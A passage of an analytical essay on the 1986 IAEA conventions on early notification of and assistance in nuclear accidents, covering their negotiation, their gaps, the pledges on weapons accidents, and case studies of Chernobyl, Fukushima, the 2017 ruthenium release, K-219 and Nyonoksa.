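The Soviet Union had a reputation to repair. Its expert told the final session that the drafts were the first steps towards the safety regime Gorbachev had suggested in May, which made the country look more like a sponsor of the treaties and less like the reason for them. It also joined early. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists it as the fifth party, with ratification on 23 December 1986. China followed in September 1987, the United States in 1988, France in 1989 and Britain in 1990. These dates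 are weak evidence of enthusiasm, though, because a Soviet ratification did not have to get through an independent parliament.

Governments that wanted to keep building reactors also had a motive to reach an agreement. Italy's expert said that continuing to develop nuclear power without public support would be difficult and inadvisable, and that a meaningful agreement would help win that support.

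The conventions also required little of governments. The experts from Belgium, Brazil and the United States were pleased that neither would require more money for the IAEA. A state that had an accident would be the first to judge whether it was serious enough to report, and no state had to give help. Austria's expert found the compromise "somewhat disappointing". His Swedish colleague stressed that no multilateral treaty had imposed binding obligations of this type before. Both views were reasonable, and so many states probably accepted something so new in four weeks because the conventions required so little of them.

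### When the duty to report begins

Under Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state has to report an accident if all of the following are true:

- The accident involves a facility or activity on the convention's list, and that facility or activity belongs to the state or to people or companies under its jurisdiction or control.
- Radioactive material is escaping or is likely to escape.
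- The material has crossed into another state or may do so.
- It could be significant for radiation safety there.

The list covers reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive sources in medicine, industry and research, and nuclear power supplies in spacecraft. It includes reactors "wherever located", so it also covers those on submarines and warships. Switzerland's expert noted that this was the first multilateral treaty to cover military nuclear facilities. The convention's military exclusion therefore applies to nuclear weapons and weapons tests, but not to all military uses of nuclear material.

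The words "likely" and "may" mean that a government should report before anything reaches its neighbours. But the convention does not name anyone to judge how likely that is. The Dutch expert pointed out that the state that had the accident would decide, at least at first, what was significant and whether another state would really be affected. There was also no common understanding of "radiological safety significance". The Swiss expert said that European governments had interpreted the same international limits in very different ways after Chernobyl. He and the Canadian and Portuguese experts asked for a clearer definition, but the text that governments adopted in September doesn't contain one.

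Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed that a state also be required to report any accident that made it take emergency measures to protect its own population. This trigger would have been much harder to dispute, because a government may convince itself that the wind is favourable but will know if it has evacuated a town. Some experts objected that the board had asked only for a treaty on accidents with possible effects across borders, and the proposal failed. The Dutch expert accepted the final text on what he called an implicit understanding that an accident requiring extensive protective measures at home would count. That understanding is in the meeting record but not in the treaty, so a reluctant government can ignore it.

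Another version, from seven states including India and France, would have covered releases that could matter in areas beyond any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. In the adopted text, contamination at sea triggers the duty to notify only if it could matter for another state.

Australia's expert said for the record that he read these terms broadly, with a presumption in favour of reporting. He also took "accident" to include terrorist attacks and sabotage. The convention does not mention war, and whether it applies during one became a pressing question with the fighting around Ukraine's nuclear plants.

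### What a state has to tell, and to whom

Article 2 requires the state to report in two stages. It must first notify "forthwith" the IAEA and the states that are or may be affected. This notice needs only the nature, time and place of the accident. The state must then "promptly" provide the details in Article 5, such as the size of the release and the weather forecast, and update them as the situation develops.

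The split lets a government send the first message before it knows the cause of the accident. The second only has to contain the data the government has at the time, including an "assumed" cause if it has not established one. Gorbachev said he waited until 14 May because he needed a more precise analysis. Under these rules, that would not excuse a late notification.

A state has to give the accident's exact location only "where appropriate". Canada's expert insisted that this phrase qualified the word "exact" and did not let a state omit the location altogether. A navy could presumably give a damaged submarine's rough position and withhold the precise one.

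A state can notify its neighbours directly or through the IAEA, and under Article 4 the agency must immediately pass the message on to all parties to the convention, all IAEA member states and any other state that may be affected. Two governments that have broken off relations can therefore exchange a warning without speaking to each other. The agency provides further details on request to parties, member states and international organisations. An affected state that belonged to neither the IAEA nor the convention would not be entitled to these details, as Argentina's expert complained.

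Every party must also name a contact point available around the clock. Had this rule been in force on 28 April, Swedish officials would have known whom to call in Moscow, but they would not necessarily have had a right to an answer. Article 6 requires a state that is already providing information about an accident to respond to further questions as far as reasonably practicable. Read literally, it does not help a government that has found fallout and wants to know where it came from. The drafters also dropped an article that would have required affected states to send their measurements to the agency for distribution to others. Argentina's expert called the article vital because it would have let everyone follow the spread of the cloud. It would also have pooled evidence from states that detected the fallout independently.

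Argentina also objected to a change in Article 5 that affects how safely a government can be honest with its rivals. Under the original proposal, other states were to use the information to protect people's health, not for political ends or to protect commercial interests. The adopted version lets them use it without restriction unless the notifying state provided it in confidence. A government can ask for secrecy, which makes it easier to share sensitive details but harder for the recipient to warn the public. If it does not ask, the convention does not prevent a rival from using its report as propaganda.

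### Chernobyl under the new rules

Chernobyl was a reactor, and it was releasing radioactive material from the first minute of the accident. If the convention had been in force in April 1986, the duty to notify would therefore have depended on whether the release might be significant for another state.

On a strict reading, the Soviet Union owed a notification on Saturday morning. The operators worked for the state, and anyone who understood what had happened to the core would have expected the cloud to travel. The leaders in Moscow could have cited the false reports from the plant as an excuse until Izrael's warning on Sunday. The notification was due by Sunday afternoon at the latest, more than 30 hours before the television announcement and about two days before the first messages to foreign governments.

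A Soviet notification of the accident would have had to go to the IAEA and to every state that might be affected, including at least Poland, Romania and the countries around the Baltic. Much of the detailed information was also available.

| Information due under Article 5 | What Soviet officials had |
|---|---|
| Time, place and facility | Known on Saturday morning |
| Assumed cause and likely development | Still wrong on Monday, when the Politburo heard that hydrogen had probably exploded |
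| Quantity, composition and height of the release | No reliable figures, but specialists could have made estimates |
| Weather and monitoring results | In the hands of Izrael's service by Sunday |
| Protective measures | The decision on Sunday morning to evacuate Pripyat |

The notification convention would not have corrected the false reports from the plant, which took up most of the first day. It might have shortened the silence after that, because an office in Moscow would have been responsible for notifying Vienna, and the Politburo members who wanted a quick statement would have had a legal argument for one. But anyone who preferred to wait could have pointed to the convention's vague wording on when notification was required. Disclosure about a day earlier seems a reasonable guess.

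People in Pripyat and Kyiv would have gained nothing directly from the notification convention. It obliges states to inform other states and the IAEA, but lets each state decide what to tell its own citizens.

### Deadlines, inspection and penalties

Governments could have made the duty to notify much firmer. The convention says "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, so a state that takes a day can still claim to have acted promptly. It also sets no radiation level above which a state must report. Sweden's expert expected neighbouring countries to agree on well-defined trigger levels between themselves, and Article 9 allows this. In his closing statement, van Gorkom listed the threshold among the questions that might need more study.

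Under the convention, the IAEA has no power to investigate an accident that a state has not reported. Even after a state reports one, the agency can't send inspectors to check the report. Article 8 comes closest to a safeguard against unreported accidents. Under it, the agency helps plan radiation monitoring for states that are party to the convention, have no nuclear activities of their own, and border a country that has a nuclear programme but is not a party. Luxembourg, which had no reactors but was next to a large French plant, would not qualify once France had joined.

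Iran's expert proposed that the article on arrangements between neighbours mention advance emergency planning, because he thought notification would be useful only if plans already existed. The American expert opposed the proposal, and Iran withdrew it.

A state that breaks the rules faces no penalty. If another state complains, the two must first consult. After a year without a settlement, either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A ruling might embarrass a government that had kept quiet, and fear of one might make others more careful, but it would come too late to help people who needed iodine tablets. A state can also declare on joining that it does not accept arbitration or referral to the Court.

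The convention is stricter about withdrawal, which takes effect only a year after a state gives notice. A government therefore can't escape the duty to report a nuclear accident by quitting the treaty once the accident has happened.

France's expert said that, in his government's view, a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security. No article in the text makes such an exception for accidents that a state must report, and France did not repeat the claim in the declaration it made when it ratified. A state at war would still find this reading attractive.

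### The argument over nuclear weapons

The most difficult question in the negotiations was whether the duty should cover nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted it to. On 11 August, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed applying the convention to any nuclear accident on a state's territory or in an activity under its control. Iran also submitted a version that named weapons and weapons tests. Iran's expert said that two countries rejected both proposals. He did not name them, but the United States was evidently one, because the American expert told the final session that his instructions until the day before had been to oppose any explicit or implicit inclusion of weapons.

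The United States cited national security and claimed that weapons accidents were not hazardous enough to need detailed treaty obligations. India's expert answered that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear-weapon states would have almost nothing to report and so no reason to object. On security, he said that other countries needed only immediate notice of an accident so that they could protect their people. He was right that a bare notice reveals very little about how a weapon is built, but it can reveal where the weapon was, which is sometimes secret.

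On the last day van Gorkom presented a compromise that became Article 3, a single sentence allowing states to report nuclear accidents other than those specified in Article 1. Iran's expert had threatened to block the consensus and Spain's had said that his country would stay out, but both dropped their opposition. Luxembourg's expert regretted that such reports were not obligatory.

Article 3 adds almost nothing by itself, because states can already send warnings without a treaty. Its purpose was to give the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) a provision under which they could make promises. Van Gorkom appealed to them to make those promises at the special session in September. The Los Angeles Times reported that all five pledged to disclose any weapons accident that appeared likely to affect a neighbouring country.

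Their wording varied. The American expert had already said in August that his government would report all accidents that affected or could affect other countries "as a matter of national policy". The Soviet expert said, less directly, that the agreed text created favourable conditions for nuclear-weapon states to inform others about accidents with weapons or nuclear explosions, and that his country was prepared to proceed in that way. China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) confirmed in a note of 24 November that China would report such accidents "on a voluntary basis". Britain repeated its pledge when it ratified in 1990, saying it "would in practice notify" the IAEA and affected states of an accident to military facilities or equipment.

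It is unclear whether these promises are legally binding. In 1974, in a dispute over French nuclear tests in the Pacific, the International Court of Justice held that a public declaration can create a legal obligation if the government making it intends to be bound. The word "voluntary" suggests that these governments did not intend to be bound. But they made the pledges to persuade other states to accept a weaker treaty, and some of those states said they were relying on the pledges. India called the convention defective but ratified it "in view of the solemn assurances" from the five, which it considered as valid as other international commitments. Egypt and Sri Lanka also referred to the assurances when they joined. Japan's expert hoped that states would treat Article 3 as a legal obligation. A government that broke its promise would lose credibility, but it would have a respectable legal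 defence.

Even if governments keep the pledges, they cover only accidents that could affect other countries, so a burning warhead that contaminates only its own base falls outside them. Van Gorkom described voluntary reporting as subject to national security considerations. When India, Pakistan and Israel joined the convention, their declarations did not include a similar promise about their own weapons.

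### The Assistance Convention

Article 2 of the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) allows any party to ask for help with a nuclear accident, wherever it began. Poland could have used it in 1986 to request medical treatment abroad or extra iodine. The convention has no list of facilities like the one in the Early Notification Convention, and Egypt's expert understood the assistance convention to have a broader scope. A state that had an accident with a nuclear weapon could therefore probably ask for help under the assistance convention without having had to report the accident under the Early Notification Convention.

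A state that needs help asks another party directly or through the IAEA, and specifies what it needs as far as it can. The other state must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it doesn't have to agree to help. Parties are supposed to tell the agency in advance which experts and equipment they could make available. The agency passes on requests and, if the requesting state wants it to, coordinates the help.

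Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the state in need directs the whole operation on its territory. The helping state should consult its host and choose someone to supervise its people and equipment there. This protects the host's sovereignty, which matters when specialists from a rival country are working at a damaged reactor. Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the agreed assistance. The helpers must make every effort to coordinate with the host before telling the public about their work.

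A state may give help for free or charge the state that requested it. When deciding, it must consider where the accident began, the needs of developing countries and those of countries without nuclear plants. Luxembourg's expert thought this unacceptable, because a state that had caused an accident could still bill its neighbour for helping to clean up the fallout. He wanted whoever was responsible for the contamination to pay, and said his government was very unlikely to sign. Neither convention gives victims a right to compensation from the state where the accident happened, and Austria's expert called this the most urgent subject for further work.

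The helpers receive broad legal protection. The host state may not arrest or prosecute them for what they do in the course of their duties, or sue them for damage they cause. It takes over claims by third parties and compensates the helping state for deaths, injuries and lost equipment. These rules on claims do not protect anyone who causes harm through wilful misconduct. Argentina's expert complained that the text read like a commercial service contract written to protect the provider, with a country in an emergency carrying every risk. The American expert replied, in effect, that his government would find it easier to offer help if states accepted these terms. States may opt out of the immunities and the rules on claims, but they may then have to negotiate these terms during the emergency.

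### Parties and reservations

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, of which 132 are states and four are international organisations. Thirty-one of the states have an operating nuclear power plant. The most recent to join were Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, in 2025. Six states signed in 1986 or 1987 but never ratified, including North Korea, which declared in 1986 that it would apply both conventions provisionally. In November 2023 the Assistance Convention had 128 parties, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2023), and the Early Notification Convention had 133.

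Some states declared when they joined that the duty to report was too narrow. Italy and Saudi Arabia said states should report every accident, including those that affect only their own territory. Saudi Arabia and Mauritius also objected that the duty left out nuclear weapons.

The most common reservation concerns how disputes are settled. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, 37 states have rejected compulsory arbitration, the International Court of Justice or both. They include the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan and Israel, so Britain is the only nuclear-armed state that has accepted both procedures. Ukraine and Iran have also opted out. As a result, Ukraine and Russia cannot use this convention to take each other to court for failing to report an accident unless both consent, and the same applies to Iran in its conflict with Israel and the United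 States.

Two declarations dealt directly with an enemy. Iraq said in 1988 that its ratification did not imply recognising Israel or entering into any relationship with it. Saudi Arabia declared in 1989 that joining would not lead to "any involvement with Israel on matters governed by these Conventions", which on its face would rule out warning Israel of an accident. Israel protested that such statements were political and incompatible with the purpose of the conventions, and could not change what these countries owed it under general international law. It then said it would treat each of them with "complete reciprocity". Neither Iraq nor Saudi Arabia has an operating nuclear power plant. If either notified the IAEA of an accident that might affect Israel, the agency would have to pass the warning on.

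## Civilian accidents since 1986: Fukushima and the unexplained ruthenium cloud

Two civilian accidents show how the Early Notification Convention works in peacetime. In March 2011 television helicopters filmed the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, so no government could have hidden that something was wrong. In autumn 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted over Europe, and nobody has admitted to releasing it.

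### The first messages from Fukushima

The earthquake struck at 05:46 UTC (14:46 in Japan) on 11 March 2011. The tsunami arrived within the hour and flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi, so the pumps that cooled the reactors lost power. The operator, Tepco, reported this to Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, at 06:42 UTC. By coincidence the IAEA's emergency centre heard about the earthquake in the same minute. It heard from the agency's own earthquake specialists, who warned of possible damage at four plants. The IAEA (2011) gave its board this timeline in June:

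| UTC, 11 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:21 | The IAEA contacts NISA |
| 07:48 | The IAEA offers Japan help |
| 08:45 | NISA's first message arrives and mentions only the Onagawa plant |
| 09:39 | The IAEA asks weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi |
| 09:45 | NISA's second message arrives and mentions Fukushima Daiichi as well |
| 20:02 | The IAEA sends member states its first status report |

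The same report lists Japan's first message as posted on the agency's website at 08:06, before it is supposed to have arrived, so at least one of these times is wrong.

NISA was Japan's contact point under the convention, so the IAEA knew whom to call, and it did so before Japan contacted it. Japan's first message to the IAEA about Fukushima Daiichi came three hours after Tepco had told the regulator. That was quick for a country that had just suffered the strongest earthquake in its recorded history, and much quicker than in 1986, when the IAEA waited three days to hear from Moscow.

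Japan's early reports were less complete than they were prompt. Late on 11 March, Japan reported that pressure was rising inside Unit 1 and that officials had decided to vent it, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011). The next day it reported a wider evacuation zone and preparations to hand out iodine. It also rated the accident at level 4 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs to 7. Dalton (2011) pointed out in *Radiation Leak At Fukushima-Daiichi Rated INES Level 4* that Japan gave no radiation measurements with the rating, although Tepco had already announced some. A month later Japan raised the rating to 7, the same as Chernobyl.

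The agency's regular status reports did not cover radiation levels on and around the site until 16 March, or radioactivity in food and water until 20 March. The head of the IAEA flew to Tokyo on 17 March, stressed the importance of transparency and left liaison officers there to improve communication with NISA. Prime Minister Naoto Kan promised to improve how information was collected and delivered. Collecting it was probably harder, because the tsunami had knocked out many of the plant's instruments. By June Japan had sent more than 950 messages.

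Legally, Japan seems to have sent them voluntarily. According to a footnote in the IAEA report, it did so under Article 3, the voluntary clause written with nuclear weapons in mind. Japan may have reasoned that most of the release blew out over the Pacific and that too little reached other countries to matter for safety there. But that was hard to know on the first night, when three reactors had lost their normal cooling. Article 1 applies even when an effect abroad is only possible.

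Japan got help in the same informal way. It did not invoke the Assistance Convention, but on 15 March it asked the IAEA for experts on radiation monitoring and health. A day later the agency passed Japan's request for robots and remote-controlled vehicles to the United States and France. Twenty-two countries, including Iran and Israel, offered help.

### The water discharge and what the IAEA changed

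On 4 April Tepco began pumping more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, to free storage space for water that was far more radioactive. Japan told foreign diplomats only that day. South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it beforehand, and China asked for prompt and accurate information. In its report to the IAEA that June, the Japanese government conceded that it had not given its neighbours enough notice.

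This lapse is harder to excuse than the gaps in the first messages. Japan didn't need measurements to announce something it was about to do, and giving even a day's notice would have been easy. But the Early Notification Convention gave the neighbours a poor basis for complaint. It covers contamination at sea only if it could matter for another state, and Japan could argue that the water would be harmless by the time it reached anyone. The UN law of the sea separately requires states to warn others likely to suffer from pollution, but it also leaves the polluter to judge which states those are.

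After Fukushima, governments changed the IAEA's working practices but did not amend the convention. During the accident the agency had mostly passed on information that Japan had confirmed, which frustrated governments that wanted to know what would happen next. In September 2011 member states endorsed an action plan under which the agency would analyse the available information in future emergencies and publish likely scenarios. The agency also replaced its password-protected website for emergency messages with a new one, USIE, which combined those messages with reports on lesser events. These changes help when a state reports an accident but explains it badly, though they do much less when no state reports anything, which was the problem in 2017.

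### A cloud without an owner

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told its European colleagues that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air, a radioactive metal that forms when uranium or plutonium splits and does not occur in nature. Within days, 27 other European countries had found it too, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). The highest reading the IAEA circulated, from Bucharest on 30 September, was 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. That is about one radioactive decay every seven seconds in each cubic metre, a level that was harmless to breathe.

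Stations can detect far less than that. They pump air through a filter for a day or a week to collect dust from a huge volume of air. They then measure the gamma rays from the filter, whose energies identify the elements in the dust. Many of the stations belong to an informal network called the Ring of Five, whose laboratories exchange even trace findings. In 1986 Forsmark had first searched its own buildings for a leak, but by 2017 specialists could compare readings from a whole continent without waiting for a government to explain them.

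The first clue to the source was that the stations' filters had caught almost nothing except ruthenium. A reactor accident would also have released iodine, caesium and many other elements. Ruthenium alone pointed to a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates its elements. There was also far too much ruthenium to have come from a medical source melted down by accident.

*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) contains the main body of evidence, more than 1,300 readings. They came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. The Romanian readings were especially useful because stations there took several a day, while most others in Europe took one a week. They show the cloud crossing the country from east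 to west between 29 September and 3 October. Romania was therefore not the source, although it had the highest reading in Europe.

### Tracing the cloud backwards

To find where a cloud came from, scientists run a weather model in reverse. They release thousands of imaginary particles at a station at the time of its measurement, and the model carries them back along the winds of the preceding days. This shows how strongly a release at any given place and time would have affected that station. Repeating this for every measurement gives a set of equations:

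*y*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₁*S*₁ + *M*ᵢ₂*S*₂ + …

Here *y*ᵢ is the reading at station *i*, each *S* is the unknown amount released at one place and time, and each *M* is the sensitivity from the weather model. The scientists then look for the location, date and size of the release that best reproduces all the readings.

France's radiation safety institute was already applying this method in October 2017 and quickly identified the southern Urals as the most likely origin (Saunier and colleagues, 2019, *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*). Western, Millington and colleagues (2020), in *Source estimation of an unexpected release of Ruthenium-106 in 2017*, divided the globe into squares half a degree wide and tested each one as a possible source, using the British weather service's model and 473 air measurements. They identified the same region, which contains Mayak, the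 plant whose waste tank exploded near Kyshtym in 1957. Mayak's square did not score highest, but the team found no other plausible source in the area.

The models differ much more on the amount and the date. If Mayak was the source, Western and colleagues estimate that 441 ± 13 terabecquerels were released on the afternoon of 24 September. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second.) Saunier and colleagues estimate 252 ± 13, released mostly on 26 September. These ranges are far from overlapping, so the true uncertainty must be much larger than stated, as Western and colleagues themselves suspect. Across all the studies, estimates range from a few hundred terabecquerels to about a thousand. A release of 441 terabecquerels is only 3.6 grams of ruthenium-106. That is about a sixth of the ruthenium-106 released by the 1957 explosion, and roughly forty times the amount released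 in a 1993 accident at Tomsk-7, another Russian reprocessing plant.

The most recent of these studies, *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release* (Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues, 2025), used only 30 measurements of ruthenium that had fallen to the ground or in rain, and no air-filter data. All 30 were taken more than 1,000 kilometres from Mayak. They were enough to locate the source, though less precisely than air measurements could. The study is a limited check on the earlier work, because the team searched only a rectangle covering the Urals and neighbouring parts of Russia and Kazakhstan.

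The ruthenium also gave evidence that did not depend on the weather. Some stations found traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, compared with 372 days for ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 therefore halves about every 44 days after the fuel leaves the reactor. Masson and colleagues calculated that the fuel had left its reactor only a year and a half to two years earlier. Reprocessing plants usually wait at least four years, by which time the ratio would have fallen about ten-billionfold and no filter would have shown any ruthenium-103.

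Mayak had a reason to use such fresh fuel. It had agreed to make an intensely radioactive source of cerium-144 for SOX, a neutrino experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, after a French plant declined. Cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days, so old fuel contains too little of it. In December 2017 the leaders of SOX told colleagues that "unexpected problems" had occurred during purification at Mayak. Two months later the funders cancelled the experiment because Mayak could not deliver.

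Mayak also has a military history, so the ruthenium might still have come from fuel used to make weapons plutonium, which spends only a short time in a reactor and can look younger than it is. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, tested this by measuring the stable ruthenium isotopes on an air filter from Vienna. Plutonium produces more of the heavier isotopes than uranium does when it splits, and plutonium builds up in fuel the longer a power station uses it. The filter matched fuel at the end of a long life in a VVER, a Russian type of power reactor, and did not match weapons production. Mayak routinely reprocesses this kind of VVER fuel. The result rests on a single filter from the days of the cloud, though four filters from other dates all showed natural ruthenium.

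If the accident happened at a civilian reprocessing plant, the convention's exclusion for nuclear weapons would not have covered it, because such plants are on the convention's list.

### Russia's denial

The IAEA asked 43 member states in the region whether anything had happened that could explain the ruthenium. None reported such an event, according to Hopp and colleagues. Russia's authorities referred to a statement by Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that owns Mayak, that there had been no incidents at any of its sites. Thirty-six countries sent measurements. The agency summarised them for governments on 13 October, and the document later leaked, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The document had data from six places in Russia and none in Kazakhstan, by the count of Safecast, a volunteer radiation-monitoring group.

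Russia's weather service had meanwhile found the ruthenium close to Mayak. TASS, the state news agency, reported that levels were raised at two stations in the Chelyabinsk region, Argayash and Novogorny, between 25 September and 1 October. At Kyshtym the service measured a daily fallout of 50.7 becquerels per square metre on 23 to 24 September, against a total background of 0.7 in August. The denial remained in place even though a state agency had published evidence that pointed towards a plant belonging to another part of the Russian state.

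Rosatom argued that a release of 250 terabecquerels would have pushed readings at Mayak thousands of times higher than those recorded there, and would have set off evacuation alarms. It cited an independent laboratory's checks of 250 Mayak employees, which found no excess exposure. It also said that the cerium work that autumn involved only a concentrate with barely detectable traces of ruthenium. Russian officials pointed to the higher readings in Romania. Leonid Bolshov, who chaired a commission of inquiry set up by the Russian Academy of Sciences, thought that a satellite with a radioactive power source might have burned up in the atmosphere.

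The last two explanations fail. The Romanian readings show the cloud arriving from the east, and international officials confirmed that no satellite of that kind had re-entered at the time. Rosatom's points about the plant deserve more attention, particularly the low contamination that Bolshov's commission measured in nearby soil. A French campaign group took eight soil samples just outside the restricted zone and found significant ruthenium in only one, although that one lay in the direction the cloud probably took. But a narrow plume could miss most sampling points, and ruthenium can escape as a gas, which may not settle immediately. Russia's regulator did not inspect Mayak until 26 October, a month after the release.

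Measurements by outsiders inside the plant could have done much to settle the matter. The European Union's nuclear regulators' group, ENSREG, reports in *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106* that the regulators formally asked about making them and did not get a positive answer. Bolshov's commission, which included experts from six other European countries, met twice in 2018 and officially concluded that the data were insufficient to verify a source. Jean-Luc Lachaume, a French nuclear safety commissioner who took part, told Physics Today that all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak area and all the Russian members disagreed.

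The ruthenium very probably came from an accident at a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, and Mayak is the only known candidate. What failed there is still guesswork. It is also uncertain who in Russia knew. A manager could have kept quiet about a short leak, and the regulator could then have given the IAEA a false answer in good faith. Van Leuven and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that no state had yet declared a release.

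Detection can therefore prove that an accident happened without leading the responsible state to admit it. If the Soviet Union had kept denying the Chernobyl accident, the burning reactor would have continued to produce evidence of it, whereas the ruthenium escaped in a few days at most and was gone from European air within weeks. The ruthenium endangered nobody abroad, and other governments did not need anything from Russia to protect their people. Russia lost some credibility with specialists by continuing to deny the release, but very little else.

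### Has any state invoked the convention?

No government appears to have ever sent a formal notification of an accident under Article 1. Fukushima was the worst civilian accident since the convention entered into force, and Japan sent its messages under the voluntary clause. If that accident did not trigger the mandatory duty, few accidents at civilian plants will, unless a heavy radioactive cloud crosses a land border.

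However, states routinely share information that they have no duty to report. The IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not a state invokes either convention, and governments use it to share readings and news of much smaller events. Thirty-seven countries besides Japan sent the IAEA measurements in 2011, nearly the same number as in 2017. The convention's contact points and message system have so far been more useful than its legal obligation, because they give willing governments an easy way to share what they know.

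The vague threshold in Article 1 is a further problem when a government is unwilling to report. Even if Russia had admitted the ruthenium release, it could have argued that it owed no notification because the levels abroad were too low to matter for safety. Rosatom's wording left room for that argument. In 2017 it said there had been no incidents, and in 2019 "no reportable events", though it still denied any leak. European governments could not have tested the argument in court without Russia's consent.

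The voluntary system also depends on reporting by the state concerned. Lachaume thought the release would probably rate level 4 or 5 on the INES scale (the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States was rated level 5). But the IAEA assigns no rating until a state reports an event on its own territory, so the ruthenium release has none.

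## Accidents with weapons: K-219, Nyonoksa and the stray Indian missile

Russia could keep denying the ruthenium release with few consequences, partly because the cloud endangered nobody abroad. When an accident involves a weapon, a government has more to hide, because the weapon's position or design is useful to an enemy. It also has a stronger reason to disclose the accident, because it can look like an attack.

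### K-219, October 1986

K-219 was a Soviet submarine with two reactors and 16 nuclear missiles, on patrol within range of the American coast. On Friday 3 October 1986, a week after IAEA member states adopted the two conventions, it was about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Bermuda when leaking missile fuel exploded in one of its launch tubes. Three sailors died in the blast and fire. A fourth, Sergei Preminin, died in the reactor compartment after helping to shut down the reactors by hand.

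Moscow told Washington roughly a day later. The National Security Archive (2016) dates the message to 3 October, but sources from that weekend point to Saturday the 4th. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1986) wrote that Gorbachev had sent word of a burning submarine, and added, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Put Out Fire on Sub, Tow It Northeast* (1986) also reports that Reagan heard of it on Saturday, through diplomatic channels. The message arrived two hours before TASS announced the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986). In April, by contrast, Soviet television had announced the Chernobyl accident a day before the leadership approved its messages to foreign governments.

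A White House spokesman said the Soviets had told the United States "very promptly", according to Stars and Stripes' *Soviets report 3 killed in fire on nuclear sub* (1986). The newspaper added that Moscow had never before applied its new openness about disasters to a military accident.

The Early Notification Convention did not require the message, because it only entered into force on 27 October. Had it been in force, it would have covered the submarine's reactors but not its warheads, and only if a release might matter for another state. A 1971 US–Soviet agreement was more relevant, because it obliged each side to tell the other immediately about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. TASS reported that experts saw no danger of a nuclear explosion, radioactive contamination or unauthorised action by the weapons. People in Bermuda would have cared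 mainly about contamination, while the assurance about unauthorised action was more useful to American officers watching for missile launches off their coast.

American officials gave the Los Angeles Times three reasons for the Soviet candour: Reagan and Gorbachev were due to meet in Iceland the next weekend, Moscow was still sensitive to criticism over Chernobyl, and an accident this serious was certain to come out. US Navy planes were soon photographing the damage. Chernobyl and the coming summit made this accident different. The prospect of exposure alone can't explain the candour, because this was at least the third major fire on a Soviet nuclear submarine in recent years, and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said that Moscow usually denied such things.

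The Soviet leaders also thought candour was helping them. K-219 sank on Monday 6 October, at 11:03 Moscow time, after its towline broke. The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) records the Politburo's discussion that day. Gorbachev told his colleagues that their quick reaction "had its result", since Reagan had thanked them and offered help. Someone the translators identify as Raúl Castro had also praised the speed, saying that the world used to learn of such things from the American media. Gorbachev proposed informing the Americans, the IAEA and TASS, as they had done the first time. He wanted the news on radio and television without waiting for the end of the day.

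The participants were less trusting during the rest of the meeting. Gorbachev asked whether sabotage could have sunk the submarine, and the navy's commander, Admiral Chernavin, said he had no evidence for that. Dobrynin recalled that the Americans had once raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific, and suggested leaving ships at the site to stop them from doing it again. Chernavin thought there was little left to steal from such an old design, though the punch cards for the missiles were still in a safe on board. Gorbachev decided that the announcement should mention Soviet plans for further work at the site, to keep the Americans away.

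The leaders also played down the bad news. Chernavin expected the warheads to corrode on the seabed and slowly release radioactivity, which he said would stay limited and never reach the surface. Gorbachev first suggested mentioning this, then proposed vaguer wording, and finally asked for an assurance that there was no threat of contamination. The first announcement had already omitted the missile and said only that the fire was in "one of the compartments", as translated in Bernews' *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (2019).

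This did not matter much, because the Americans had planes overhead and could check anything urgent for themselves. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said photographs showed blown-off hatches and a hole in the hull, and the Pentagon soon explained that missile fuel had caught fire. A State Department spokesman said that instruments had found no radioactivity in the air or sea, according to the White House's *News Summary* (1986). Moscow had little left to hide except the inside of the submarine, which may be why it had not answered the American offer of help by Sunday.

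### Nyonoksa, August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five nuclear scientists. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) puts the death toll at seven. The accident happened on Russian soil and involved an experimental weapon whose design was still secret, and Russia had no summit to protect.

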